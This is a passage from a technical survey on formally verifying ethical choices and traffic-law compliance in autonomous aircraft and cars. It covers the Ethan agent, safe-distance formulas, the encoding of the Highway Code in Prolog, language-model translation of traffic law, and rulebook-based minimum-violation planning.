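□(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))
□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))
□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))
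```

The last formula means that the agent selects a plan it believes risks hitting an aircraft only if it believes every untried plan carries the same risk. Together, the formulas mean that if the selected plan violates some concern, every alternative violates one at least as serious.

In the environment model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so each plan might succeed or fail. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to verify each property on a desktop computer. The formulas for these properties name the concerns instead of relying on the ranks stored in the program. Similar formulas for the brake failure would therefore have exposed an agent with reversed ranks, because it would have selected the plan that endangers the manned aircraft when two untried plans did not endanger it.

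The four formulas do not fully determine the plan order. Suppose that after the failed left turn, the agent made an emergency landing instead of returning to base. The plan order makes this the wrong choice, because landing adds two unnecessary risks to the one that both plans share. But all four formulas would still hold, because returning to base violates φ₄, and φ₄ appears in every list. The formulas rule out an agent that accepts a worse worst case than necessary, but not one that adds lesser harms for no reason. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

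"Available" also has a narrow meaning in these proofs. A plan is available only if the planner has supplied it and the agent has not yet tried it. If the intruder happened to fly straight on after both turns had failed, a second right turn might avoid it without violating any ethical principle. Ethan excludes that plan because the agent has already tried it, and the agent moves on to one that risks a collision. The proof still holds because it compares only available plans.

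Dennis and colleagues were uncomfortable with putting the extra beliefs in the running program, because these beliefs exist only for verification but could in principle change the program's behaviour. Extending the property language would have avoided this, but they left that for later. They also left open whether the method would scale to larger problems.

### Three ways of varying the plans

Dennis's lecture describes three ways of varying the plans in the aircraft study. In one version, the plans had no names or fixed consequences, and AJPF tried every combination of violated concerns to check whether the agent always selected the least unethical plan. With four concerns, each plan has 16 possible sets of violations, so three plans would produce 4,096 combinations. This is the most general of the three checks because it tests the selection mechanism without depending on any particular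 emergency.

Another version fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available. Dennis and Fisher described this check in 2024, using the emergency landing example with an empty field added as a fourth possible site. They checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft landed on a public road only if no empty field was available. The remaining version also fixed the plans and consequences but varied whether each plan succeeded, as in the intruder scenario.

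Dennis and Fisher regard the landing check as closer to validation than to verification. A formula such as "land on the road only if there is no empty field" records what people think the aircraft should do in a case they can picture, and it contains no ranks. The model checker compares the program's behaviour with that judgement, so a ranking that looked sensible as a list but led to a bad landing would fail. The check can find only mistakes that someone has thought to express as a scenario, and it does not establish whether the ranking is ethically right.

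The ranking of sites also depends on how the concerns are divided. The 2024 account uses only the four general concerns, and under these the road and the field with power lines each violate just one, "do not damage property", so they are equally ethical. In 2013 the road was clearly the better of the same two sites, because infrastructure, objects on the ground and the aircraft itself were separate concerns. Since the plan order counts concerns, splitting one into two can make a plan look worse, and merging two can hide a difference between plans.

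In 2018 Dennis and Fisher acknowledged that researchers lack a good account of what should count as a single concern. They pointed out that Ethan treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety.

### What the labels leave out

Dennis and colleagues wrote the routes and labels for each emergency by hand instead of using real planners, because they were studying what the agent did with them. The study therefore gives no evidence that software could produce correct labels in the seconds after a brake failure. If a planner missed the person standing to the right of the runway, the agent would believe that turning right endangered only the aircraft, and it would turn right without invalidating any of the proofs.

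Even a correct label doesn't indicate how severe or how likely a violation is. Dennis and colleagues state that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* also describes plans that "risk" violating a concern, without giving a probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of touching the manned aircraft's wing therefore gets the same label as a near-certain collision, and the agent would destroy itself and a row of runway lights to avoid either.

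Almost any emergency landing could conceivably hurt someone, which makes it hard for the planner to decide which plans to label with "do not collide with people". If a very cautious planner labeled every plan this way, the plans would tie at the highest rank and the agent would choose between them by property damage. A less cautious planner would leave the label off when the chance of hurting someone seemed small enough. Somebody has to set that threshold, and the choice, which is outside both the ethical policy and the proof, may matter more than the ranking.

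*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023), a model-checking study of teams of people and drones, describes a case in which the degree of harm matters. A drone is about to lose power over a football stadium during a match. It can crash into the stadium or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft. Under the ranks that Dennis and colleagues used for the brake failure, Ethan would crash into the stadium, because people on the ground have rank 3 and a manned aircraft has rank 4. It would make the same choice whether the stadium held ten spectators or fifty thousand. If the policy had only the general concern "do not harm people", the two options would be equal.

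Ethan is designed on the assumption that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap and each ranks a concern that the other omits, the agent has no information about which of those concerns is more serious, so it may be unable to compare two plans. For unfamiliar places, Dennis and colleagues suggested, but did not build, a local computer agent that could send the aircraft information about what its general concerns mean there.

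More recently, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues have argued that machine ethics should account for uncertainty and choose among sequences of actions. Ethan, by contrast, evaluates one plan at a time. In the intruder scenario, it tries a left turn because that plan ranks best on its own, without accounting for whether the seconds lost will make the next option more dangerous.

NASA engineers have approached the same choice without such labels. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Mark Skoog of NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center describes EVAA, an architecture with a separate safety monitor for each hazard, such as terrain or other aircraft. Each monitor estimates how bad the consequences will be if it does not get control. A component called the moral compass then gives control to the monitor that predicts the worst consequences.

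As in Ethan, people supply the values, and the final comparison is deliberately simple. A regulator could give the aircraft one set of rules over open country and another over a city, much as Ethan's policies change with context. But EVAA uses numerical weights instead of Ethan's strict order, and it compares the dangers of ignoring each hazard rather than the harms each plan might cause. Instead of a proof, Skoog proposes putting the aircraft through many hazardous situations in simulation and flight tests until the data justify trusting it as much as a human. These tests can include the sensors and the aircraft's real dynamics, which the Ethan proofs leave out, but are not exhaustive.

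### Forbidding actions instead of ranking them

*Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) adapts one of the Ethan aircraft examples to deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It labels actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, without ranking harms. The unmanned aircraft has to cross an airport and take off without hitting obstacles such as buildings and support vehicles. For instance, it must move forward into take-off if it meets no obstacle, and must not turn right at a certain point if an obstacle is there.

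An algorithm builds a graph with a transition from each state of the aircraft to every other. It then replaces each transition that involves a forbidden action with a loop that keeps the aircraft in its current state. Ghosh and Smith examined the resulting graph of permitted behaviour with the NuSMV model checker.

They wrote their questions in computation tree logic, or CTL, a branching-time logic. The formulas for Ethan describe what must hold on every run. CTL can also express that something holds on at least one. EF p means that some path from the present state eventually reaches p, and AG p means that p holds at every point on every path. Their six queries were:

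| CTL query, simplified | Meaning |
|---|---|
| EF take_off | The aircraft can eventually take off |
| EG (forward ∨ stop ∨ turn ∨ take_off) | On some path, it is always doing one of these four things |
| EF stop | It can be stopped at some point |
| EF (distance = 150) | It can reach a distance of 150 |
| AG (distance ≠ 250) | It never reaches a distance of 250 on any path |
| EF obstacle_2 | It can encounter obstacle 2 |

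Ghosh and Smith ran the queries on airports with 3 to 40 obstacles. Each query took between about 41 and 116 milliseconds, and none took more than a third longer with 40 obstacles than with 3. They conclude that the method scales. It is far faster than the Ethan checks, as expected for a tool that works on a model.

The queries also establish much less about ethical choice. Five of the six test only whether a suitable path exists. A path to take-off may exist even if the aircraft's software would never follow it. One query is trivially true because the aircraft begins in a stopped state. None tests whether the aircraft avoids obstacles on every path. The algorithm deletes the forbidden transitions before the search begins, so forbidden moves are absent because of how the model is built.

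The larger difference from Ethan appears when every option is bad. Ghosh and Smith's aircraft can always obey its prohibitions by staying where it is. An aircraft with failed brakes or an empty tank does not have that option, and the three labels give it no way to choose between two forbidden actions.

Deontic logicians have long studied rules for such cases, called contrary-to-duty obligations, which state what an agent must do once it has violated another duty. Dennis and colleagues compare Ethan's policy to these rules but note that a contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect only after the agent has violated the higher duty, whereas all of Ethan's concerns apply from the start. An aircraft that cannot avoid risking a collision with another aircraft therefore still has reason to avoid the power lines.

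## Can road traffic rules be stated precisely enough to check an automated vehicle?

The first aircraft proofs avoided rules about specific distances, but a car constantly has to judge gaps, and traffic law seldom specifies how large they must be. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, trace the difficulty to a split between two sets of rules. Manufacturers follow detailed technical standards for parts such as brakes, which are fairly easy to express in logic. Drivers follow broad duties such as taking "due care and attention", which courts can apply to situations that no legislator foresaw. Once software does the driving, engineers have to satisfy the drivers' duties as well.

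The duty to keep a safe distance is a good test. Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, contains a similar duty, but neither text gives a distance in metres.

### From a duty to a distance

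In 2016, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, turned the Convention's duty into a calculation. They imagined that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can until it stops, that the car behind does the same, and that a gap is safe if the two never touch. This version assumed that an automated car reacts instantly. A year later, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, added a reaction time, during which the car behind keeps its original speed. In most cases, the gap must then exceed:

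```
v·δ + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)
```

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car ahead, δ is the reaction time, and b and c are the maximum braking decelerations of the car behind and the car ahead. The first term is the distance the car behind covers before it starts to brake, and the second is its braking distance. The third term, the braking distance of the car ahead, reduces the gap needed because that car also moves forward before it stops.

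Suppose the car behind is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the car ahead at 25 m/s. If the braking limits are 8 m/s² for the car behind and 10 m/s² for the car ahead, and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds, the required gap is 9 + 56.25 − 31.25 = 34 metres. Other assumptions give very different answers at the same two speeds:

| Reaction time (s) | Braking, car behind (m/s²) | Braking, car ahead (m/s²) | Required gap (m) |
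|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 10 | 55 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.3 | 8 | stops instantly | 65 |

The law does not specify which of these rows to use. German legal commentary mentions speed, the road surface and human reaction time, but no fixed distance. For the 2016 study, Rizaldi and his co-authors took braking limits from tyre-friction figures used in crash reconstruction, which gave 7.84 m/s² for cars and 6.86 m/s² for trucks and buses on a dry road. An automated car may have accurate data on its own brakes, but it has to estimate how hard the car ahead can brake, and if that estimate is too low, the calculated gap will be too small.

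The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens earlier. Suppose the car behind can brake at 10 m/s² and the car ahead at only 5 m/s². The formula gives −8.5 metres, which would permit any gap. But the car behind starts out faster and would hit the other car while both were still moving unless the gap exceeded about 6 metres. Rizaldi and colleagues derived a separate expression for such cases.

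They then used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that their checker always applies the right expression. It accepts a gap exactly when the two modelled cars cannot collide. The 2016 work also proved the main formula, which an earlier proof about adaptive cruise control had taken as an axiom. Isabelle cannot establish whether a court would accept 10 m/s² as a reasonable estimate of how hard another car can brake.

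### Which vehicle is "ahead"?

A checker also has to decide which vehicle the duty concerns. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues based their 2020 paper, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then defined its terms mathematically and wrote the formula. They used metric temporal logic, which, unlike AJPF, can attach time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually".

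In simplified notation, their distance rule is:

```
□( sameLane(ego, other) ∧ inFrontOf(ego, other)
     ∧ ¬cutInBegan(other, within the last t seconds)
   → keepsSafeDistance(ego, other) )
```

"Ego" is the automated vehicle. Another vehicle is in front of ego if its rear bumper is further along the road than ego's front bumper. Maierhofer and colleagues measure this along the centre line of the lane, so the definition also works on bends. Two vehicles are in the same lane if they both occupy any part of it. A truck that drifts a few centimetres into ego's lane therefore counts as being in that lane, and ego must immediately keep a full safe distance from it.

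The cut-in condition gives the automated car t seconds from the start of a cut-in to restore the distance, so a driver who squeezes into the gap doesn't immediately put it in breach of the rule. In the English wording given in *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a decision-making system that uses these formalised rules, the StVO allows for such cases only through the word "generally", so someone has to choose the value of t.

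The plain-language version is ambiguous. It requires ego to avoid a collision "even if one or several vehicles suddenly stop", which could include a vehicle that crashes and stops dead. *SanDRA*'s distance formula for this rule, worked through above, assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at a limited rate. In the example, the formula requires 34 metres, but a vehicle that stops dead would require 65 metres. A lawyer could approve the sentence with the longer distance in mind while the software enforced the shorter one.

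Maierhofer and colleagues present nine rules, four general and five specific to motorways. A second rule from section 4(1) forbids braking abruptly without reason. Others cover speed limits, obstructing traffic, stopping, reversing, leaving an emergency lane in congestion and making room for vehicles joining the motorway. The rule against driving faster than traffic in a lane to the left has three exceptions. One lets the automated vehicle pass a slow queue at a "slightly higher speed", another phrase that has to be given a numerical value. The team evaluated the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs, and with neither.

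Legislators can also avoid the calculation by setting a fixed minimum distance. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, formalise the Chinese motorway rule as a gap of at least 100 metres above 100 km/h and at least 50 metres at or below it. At 108 km/h, the car in the example would need 100 metres in China, almost three times the 34 metres calculated for Germany. The Chinese rule is much easier to check but also much cruder, since the distance is the same on wet and dry roads and the formula as written requires 50 metres even in a traffic jam.

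### Overtaking and "as soon as possible"

Rizaldi and colleagues put three overtaking duties from Germany's traffic code (StVO) into temporal logic. The driver must not endanger anyone behind when moving left, must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the vehicle just overtaken. The researchers divided the manoeuvre by the moments at which the car touches or fully crosses the lane boundary, and proved that their software detects these moments correctly.

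In their formulas, both "endanger" and "obstruct" mean failing to keep a safe distance from the vehicle behind. This loses a distinction they drew in their own legal analysis. A driver moving left may cause a following driver to slow down, provided that this is safe, but a driver returning to the right must not force anyone to brake.

"As soon as possible" was harder. Their first version was:

□(merging ↔ safeToReturn)

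The double arrow means that the car begins to merge if and only if there is enough room. The three formulas were tested on one simulated manoeuvre, generated by an existing trajectory planner, in which a car at 16.7 m/s overtakes another at 11.1 m/s. The car satisfied the other two rules but broke this one, because it did not always merge when it had room. The test passed when the double arrow was replaced with a single one, so that the car merges only if there is enough room.

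The weaker formula drops the duty to return promptly, so a car that stayed in the left lane for the next hundred kilometres would satisfy it. The original was too strict, however, because "merging" marks only the instant when the car starts to return, and there is normally room to return for longer than that. A sensible rule would give the car a few seconds, though the StVO doesn't specify how many. Rizaldi and colleagues mention a logic with explicit times that could express such a rule.

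### British rules as advice to the car

The agent methods used for aircraft also work on roads, and other parts of the car handle calculations such as braking distance. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher describe earlier work in which they programmed a subset of road junction rules into an agent and verified the agent by model checking.

Alves and colleagues propose, but have not yet built, a second agent that would weigh traffic rules against harm to people. In one example, the light is green but a pedestrian is hurrying across, so this agent would recommend braking. They count this as failing to respect a traffic rule. But a green light normally gives drivers permission to go, so a driver who waits for a pedestrian has not broken the rule. The example treats that permission as a duty, which creates a conflict that is not in the law.

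Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, covered far more of the law. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in the logic programming language Prolog. The totals are similar by coincidence, because they left out rules that did not concern automated cars and split others in two. The resulting program, RoTRA, receives the car's beliefs and intentions and returns a list of actions. It labels each one "must" if the law requires it and "should" if the Code only recommends it. For example:

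```
if   visibility is seriously reduced  (standard driving)
then headlights on: must
     fog lights on: should
```

This comes from rule 226, under which drivers "may also use" fog lights in poor visibility. The Prolog version turns that permission into a recommendation. Under the Code, visibility is "generally" seriously reduced when drivers cannot see more than 100 metres. RoTRA leaves this judgement to the car, which reports only whether it believes visibility is seriously reduced.

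Some rules make little sense for a machine. Collenette and colleagues left out rule 94, which forbids tinted glasses in poor visibility. McLachlan and colleagues raise the harder case of rule 161, which requires drivers to use their mirrors effectively. The rule is meant to make drivers aware of what is behind them, but an automated car can detect this with sensors instead of mirrors. They also ask who should make sure that children's seat belts stay fastened when nobody is driving. Legislators have to decide that, however carefully the rules are translated.

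RoTRA treats emergencies as a separate context, in which most rules do not apply. It does not represent the Code's implicit order of authority, in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent ones. It also does not check whether its recommendations contradict each other. The car makes the final decision, and ranking the rules is a separate problem.

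Collenette and colleagues connected RoTRA to simulated cars and ran them through simple scenarios, such as obeying traffic lights, as a possible model for a "virtual driving test". Because the rules are separate from the driving software, a regulator could examine them without seeing a manufacturer's code, and a manufacturer could replace them when the car crossed a border. Both advantages depend on the car reporting its beliefs accurately. They assume that it does, but caution that Volkswagen's emissions software behaved differently during tests.

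### Before, during and after the drive

Engineers can use a rule written in logic at different times, and the kind of evidence they get depends on when they use it. A proof made before the car drives covers every situation in a model, but it requires assumptions about how other road users behave. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical account of careful driving developed by the company Mobileye. Its safety argument is that no collision occurs if all vehicles comply with the RSS rules. The argument also assumes that other road users, such as pedestrians, follow rules.

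Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, applied model checking to three manoeuvres (following, crossing and overtaking) on a road divided into a grid. A formula can refer to the cell in front of or to the left of a vehicle. This makes "ahead" easy to define but leaves out exact distances and speeds. Tulcan and colleagues intend the method for offline work such as generating test cases.

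A monitor in a moving car uses sensor data to check only the situation the car is in, so it doesn't need a model of every possible situation. Ma and colleagues' system predicts whether the planned path will break a rule on speed, following distance, overtaking or changing lanes, and if so, substitutes a compliant path. On a set of Chinese motorway recordings, this raised the overall compliance rate from 13.85% to 84.46%. The strict distance rule may explain part of the low starting figure. More than 15% remained non-compliant even with the monitor, so it does not guarantee compliance.

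Checking afterwards uses recordings from a black box in the car or from cameras above the road. Rizaldi and colleagues applied their 2016 checker to 45 minutes of traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. The data gave the position and speed of every identified vehicle ten times a second, for a total of about 3.9 million data points. Drivers kept a safe distance at 99.74% of these points. At the other 10,000 or so, a collision would have been certain if both vehicles had braked fully.

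That figure makes the drivers look safer than they were, because it was calculated as if they reacted instantly. A one-second reaction time would add 15 metres to the required gap at 15 m/s, and many more drivers would presumably have failed. When Rizaldi and colleagues allowed for increasing measurement errors in the data, the share of points they could confirm as safe fell from 99.05% to 90.92%. The other 9% are not all violations, because this version of the checker also rejects a gap when the data are too imprecise to show whether it is safe.

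*Encoding and monitoring responsibility sensitive safety rules* likewise reports few violations of the RSS rules in selected recordings, with the chosen vehicle parameters and response times. But ordinary traffic may be a weak test of such rules. Gressenbuch and Althoff, who work on predicting violations, point out that recorded data seldom contain critical situations.

### Translating the law with language models

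Writing these formulas by hand is slow. Researchers often start with a subset of the law because encoding a whole traffic code is arduous, according to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). Several groups have therefore tried to automate the translation of traffic law into formulas.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked GPT-4.1 to translate into Prolog twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. In their method, the model first identifies who must do what and under which conditions, then describes the road scene in words, and then writes the code. They judged 15 of the 20 translations correct, compared with 12 when they gave the model worked examples and the original wording, and 11 when they rewrote the rules in more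 controlled English. With so few rules, a difference of three or four is weak evidence that the staged method is better. It also mistranslated one rule, about parking behind an edge line, that both simpler methods translated correctly.

One translation from the original wording mistakenly changed a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* left into a lane for traffic going straight ahead *and* left. All three methods failed on three rules. One forbids a driver to begin overtaking when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and no translation connected the narrow lane to the ban. The other two concern what a pedestrian may expect of oncoming traffic and whether crossing the line counts as illegal overtaking, so neither is an instruction to drivers.

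Zin and colleagues also found that the model turned vague phrases into vague code, writing conditions such as `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without ever defining them. It tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent prohibition, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. Models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from early 2025, would probably make fewer logical errors. A better model could also suggest a reaction time and braking limits, but the StVO does not specify them, so a person would still have to approve the numbers.

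A translator also has to know which provisions apply in a given situation. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to match each one to features of a road scene. At first, the model found nearly all the right features, but about four out of five of its matches were wrong. For instance, it often matched provisions that mentioned traffic lights to intersections, even when the provisions did not specify an intersection. Training a short set of extra inputs for each feature raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1, from 0.30 to 0.80.

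Jian and colleagues next derived what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features. They compared the results with human-written requirements and obtained F1 scores of 0.73 for obligations and 0.77 for prohibitions. The best competing methods scored 0.36 and 0.39. These scores measure shared words, so a wrong number in a requirement might lower a score no more than a harmless change of phrasing. The scores are therefore a rough guide to how often the requirements are legally correct.

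Jian and colleagues also installed a monitor based on their method in 20 automated vehicles at a Chinese driving competition. The vehicles drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic around them. The monitor detected that more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings, and that 85% illegally crossed or straddled lane markings. Experts confirmed its results. The 15 scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these are not failure rates for everyday driving. Vague wording cannot explain why vehicles crossed double solid yellow lines, because the rule against it is already very precise.

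## What should an automated vehicle do when its rules conflict?

Precise rules can still conflict. Suppose a car has broken down in the lane ahead, and an automated vehicle can pass it only by leaving the lane. Engineers could write an exception for broken-down cars, but they would need another for every other conflict. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider it cumbersome and often intractable to list every combination in advance. They instead use minimum-violation planning, in which the rules are ranked and the vehicle looks for the manoeuvre that violates them least.

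The Ethan aircraft agent handled rule conflicts by choosing among a few plans, each labelled with the rules it would break. A car has a continuous range of possible paths and speeds, and each may break a rule slightly or badly, so labels that record only whether a rule is broken are too coarse.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them. Each rule is a function that assigns a number to a complete outcome, including the movements of other road users. Zero means compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations.

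Each rule has its own measure of how badly it is violated. A 45 km/h speed limit might use the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so braking still reduces the violation when a car cannot avoid a collision. They never treat an outcome as infeasible, because the car has to do something even if every option is terrible.

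The priorities in a rulebook form a pre-order, so one rule may outrank another, two rules may rank equally, or their relative priority may be unspecified. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

In a small example, Censi and colleagues give a car four ways to deal with an obstacle:

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Length |
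|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: straight ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: past the obstacle, inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c: past the obstacle, outside the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d: a longer version of c | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Not being blocked has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, and neither has priority over the other. Trajectory a is therefore the worst, and c is better than d because it is shorter. Trajectories b and c cannot be ranked because b does worse on clearance, c does worse on lane keeping, and they tie on blockage, the only higher-priority rule.

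Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they let the implementer decide details that the specification does not cover. The car still has to pick one path, so someone eventually has to fill the gap. The order from best to worst is b, c, d, a if lane keeping outranks clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance outranks lane keeping. When Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in their research car's planner, it stayed in the lane under the first and crossed the boundary under the second.

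The right ranking of rules may also depend on the vehicle's job. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may rank progress above the rules on road layout and drive against traffic.

### Measuring how badly a trajectory breaks a rule

Halder and colleagues rank all their rules from first to last, so no two trajectories are incomparable. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, whose basic statements compare a measured quantity with a limit, such as "the distance to the lane boundary is at least zero". In order of priority, the rules for the broken-down car are:

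```
1.  □ ¬collision
2.  ◇ makesProgress
3.  □ (insideLeftBoundary ∧ insideRightBoundary)
```

The logic also assigns each formula a number called its robustness, which is negative when the trajectory violates the formula. In the standard version, the robustness of a basic statement is its margin. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "always" takes the smallest over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. If the car is 0.5, 0.2, −0.8 and 0.1 metres inside the left boundary at four successive moments, the robustness of "always inside the left boundary" is −0.8. Halder and colleagues convert this to a penalty of 0.8 and give any trajectory that satisfies the rule a penalty of zero.

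This standard measure depends only on the worst moment of a violation. A car that crosses the line by 0.8 metres and returns gets the same score as one that crosses by 0.8 metres and never returns. Halder and colleagues therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts, whose weight the designer chooses. Measuring only the duration also works badly. In one simulation that did this, the car moved aside for an ambulance, drove off the road and failed to return to its lane.

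### Turning ranked rules into one number

Most optimisation software minimises a single cost, whereas a ranked list of rules produces several. Halder and colleagues first divide each cost into levels. Level 0 means exact compliance, and higher levels cover successive ranges of violation. In their example, collision has levels 0 and 1, progress has levels 0 to 6, and lane keeping has levels 0 to 3.

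They then write the levels in binary, side by side, with the highest-priority rule on the left. This is the bit-shifting step, and it gives each of their five example trajectories one total:

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Binary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| a: passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
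| c: gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| e: stays in the lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| d: collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

Each trajectory's total equals 32 times its collision level, plus 4 times its progress level, plus its lane level. The car chooses the trajectory with the lowest total, so it passes and returns to its lane. Even the worst progress and lane levels together add only 27, so they can never outweigh a collision, which adds at least 32. Halder and colleagues prove that this total always ranks trajectories exactly as the prioritised levels do.

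However, sorting costs into levels can change the ranking. Trajectory c gets slightly further than a, so the planner would choose c if it compared exact costs. But the two share a progress level, so the planner compares them on the lane rule instead and chooses a.

### Testing the planner

Halder and colleagues used twelve rules for realistic traffic. The two most important, on the vehicle's physical limits and on collisions, are all-or-nothing. Each of the other ten has 31 levels of violation, so the total needs 52 bits.

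In a simulated left turn at a busy junction, the car moved aside for an ambulance and returned to its lane. It then braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The planner had not predicted the cut-in because it modeled every other vehicle as keeping its current velocity. The ambulance rule as printed requires a shift to the left, but the car moved right, so one of the two is presumably a mistake.

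Halder and colleagues also ran the planner on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark. They compared it with the usual sequential method, which minimises the violation of the first rule, fixes the result as a constraint, and moves on to the next rule. Their method took 0.38 seconds on average and the sequential one 4.9 seconds. The sequential method found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios. Where it did find one, the two methods' solutions were almost equally good.

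The failure rate is weaker evidence about sequential planning in general than it seems, because Halder and colleagues built the sequential version on their own sampling solver, which had to discard every sample that did not meet the earlier constraints. Even their faster method is not yet quick enough. In the junction test, the car was meant to replan after every 0.2 seconds of driving, but one solution took about twice that long on a workstation.

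### Weighted sums and strict priority

The more common way to combine rules is to multiply each violation by a weight and sum the results. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 100, and each level of violation of ten lesser rules has a penalty of 1. A safe trajectory that breaks each lesser rule by 11 levels has a total penalty of 110, so the car would crash instead. Raising the collision weight above 310 prevents this if each lesser rule has at most 31 levels, but an eleventh rule would raise the required weight again. Halder and colleagues also note that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret.

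Their own total is also a weighted sum, with weights of 32, 4 and 1 in the example. It preserves the priorities because each cost has a maximum level, so they can calculate large enough weights. With exact costs on a continuous scale, no such weights exist in general.

Strict priority fails in the opposite way. Halder and colleagues compare two trajectories with costs of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number belongs to the more important rule. Strict priority selects the first trajectory because its cost on that rule is 0.001 lower, even though its cost on the second rule is fifty times higher.

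In a driving simulation, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) judged a hand-drawn trajectory by looking for a better one, scoring violations from 0 to 1 (*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*). The drawn trajectory broke the rule on clearance from moving vehicles by 0.01 and the lane rule by 0.025. The replacement satisfied the clearance rule but broke the lane rule by 0.028 and the minimum-speed rule by 0.742. The drawn trajectory failed, which may be right because clearance is a safety matter, but the procedure rejects any trajectory for which even a slightly better one exists. Xiao and colleagues suggest adding a "provisional pass" for such cases.

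A strict ranking can also leave a car stuck. In the same scenario, Xiao and colleagues first tried to satisfy every rule. This was impossible, so they relaxed the lowest-ranked rule, which set a minimum speed. The car then stopped behind a parked vehicle and stayed there. This was correct under their ranking, but they thought it might be undesirable, so they also relaxed the lane rule, and the car drove past.

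The twelve-rule list of Halder and colleagues has the same weakness. It ranks lane keeping sixth and keeping to the schedule last, so a car that followed it strictly would wait behind the broken-down vehicle. Their three-rule example ranks progress above lane keeping, but this order also has a drawback, because a car could leave its lane by any distance to gain a single level of progress.

Both methods can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose three trajectories violate two rules by (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). Strict priority always picks one of the first two. So does a weighted sum, whatever the weights, because the third trajectory has a higher weighted total than at least one of the others. But if a violation of up to 6 is acceptable on each rule, only the third trajectory is acceptable.

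### Thresholds, and who sets them

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) builds such thresholds into rulebooks. Any value at or below a rule's threshold counts as zero, which lets lower-priority rules decide among acceptable trajectories. Values above the threshold are compared strictly, so a difference of 0.001 can still decide which trajectory ranks higher.

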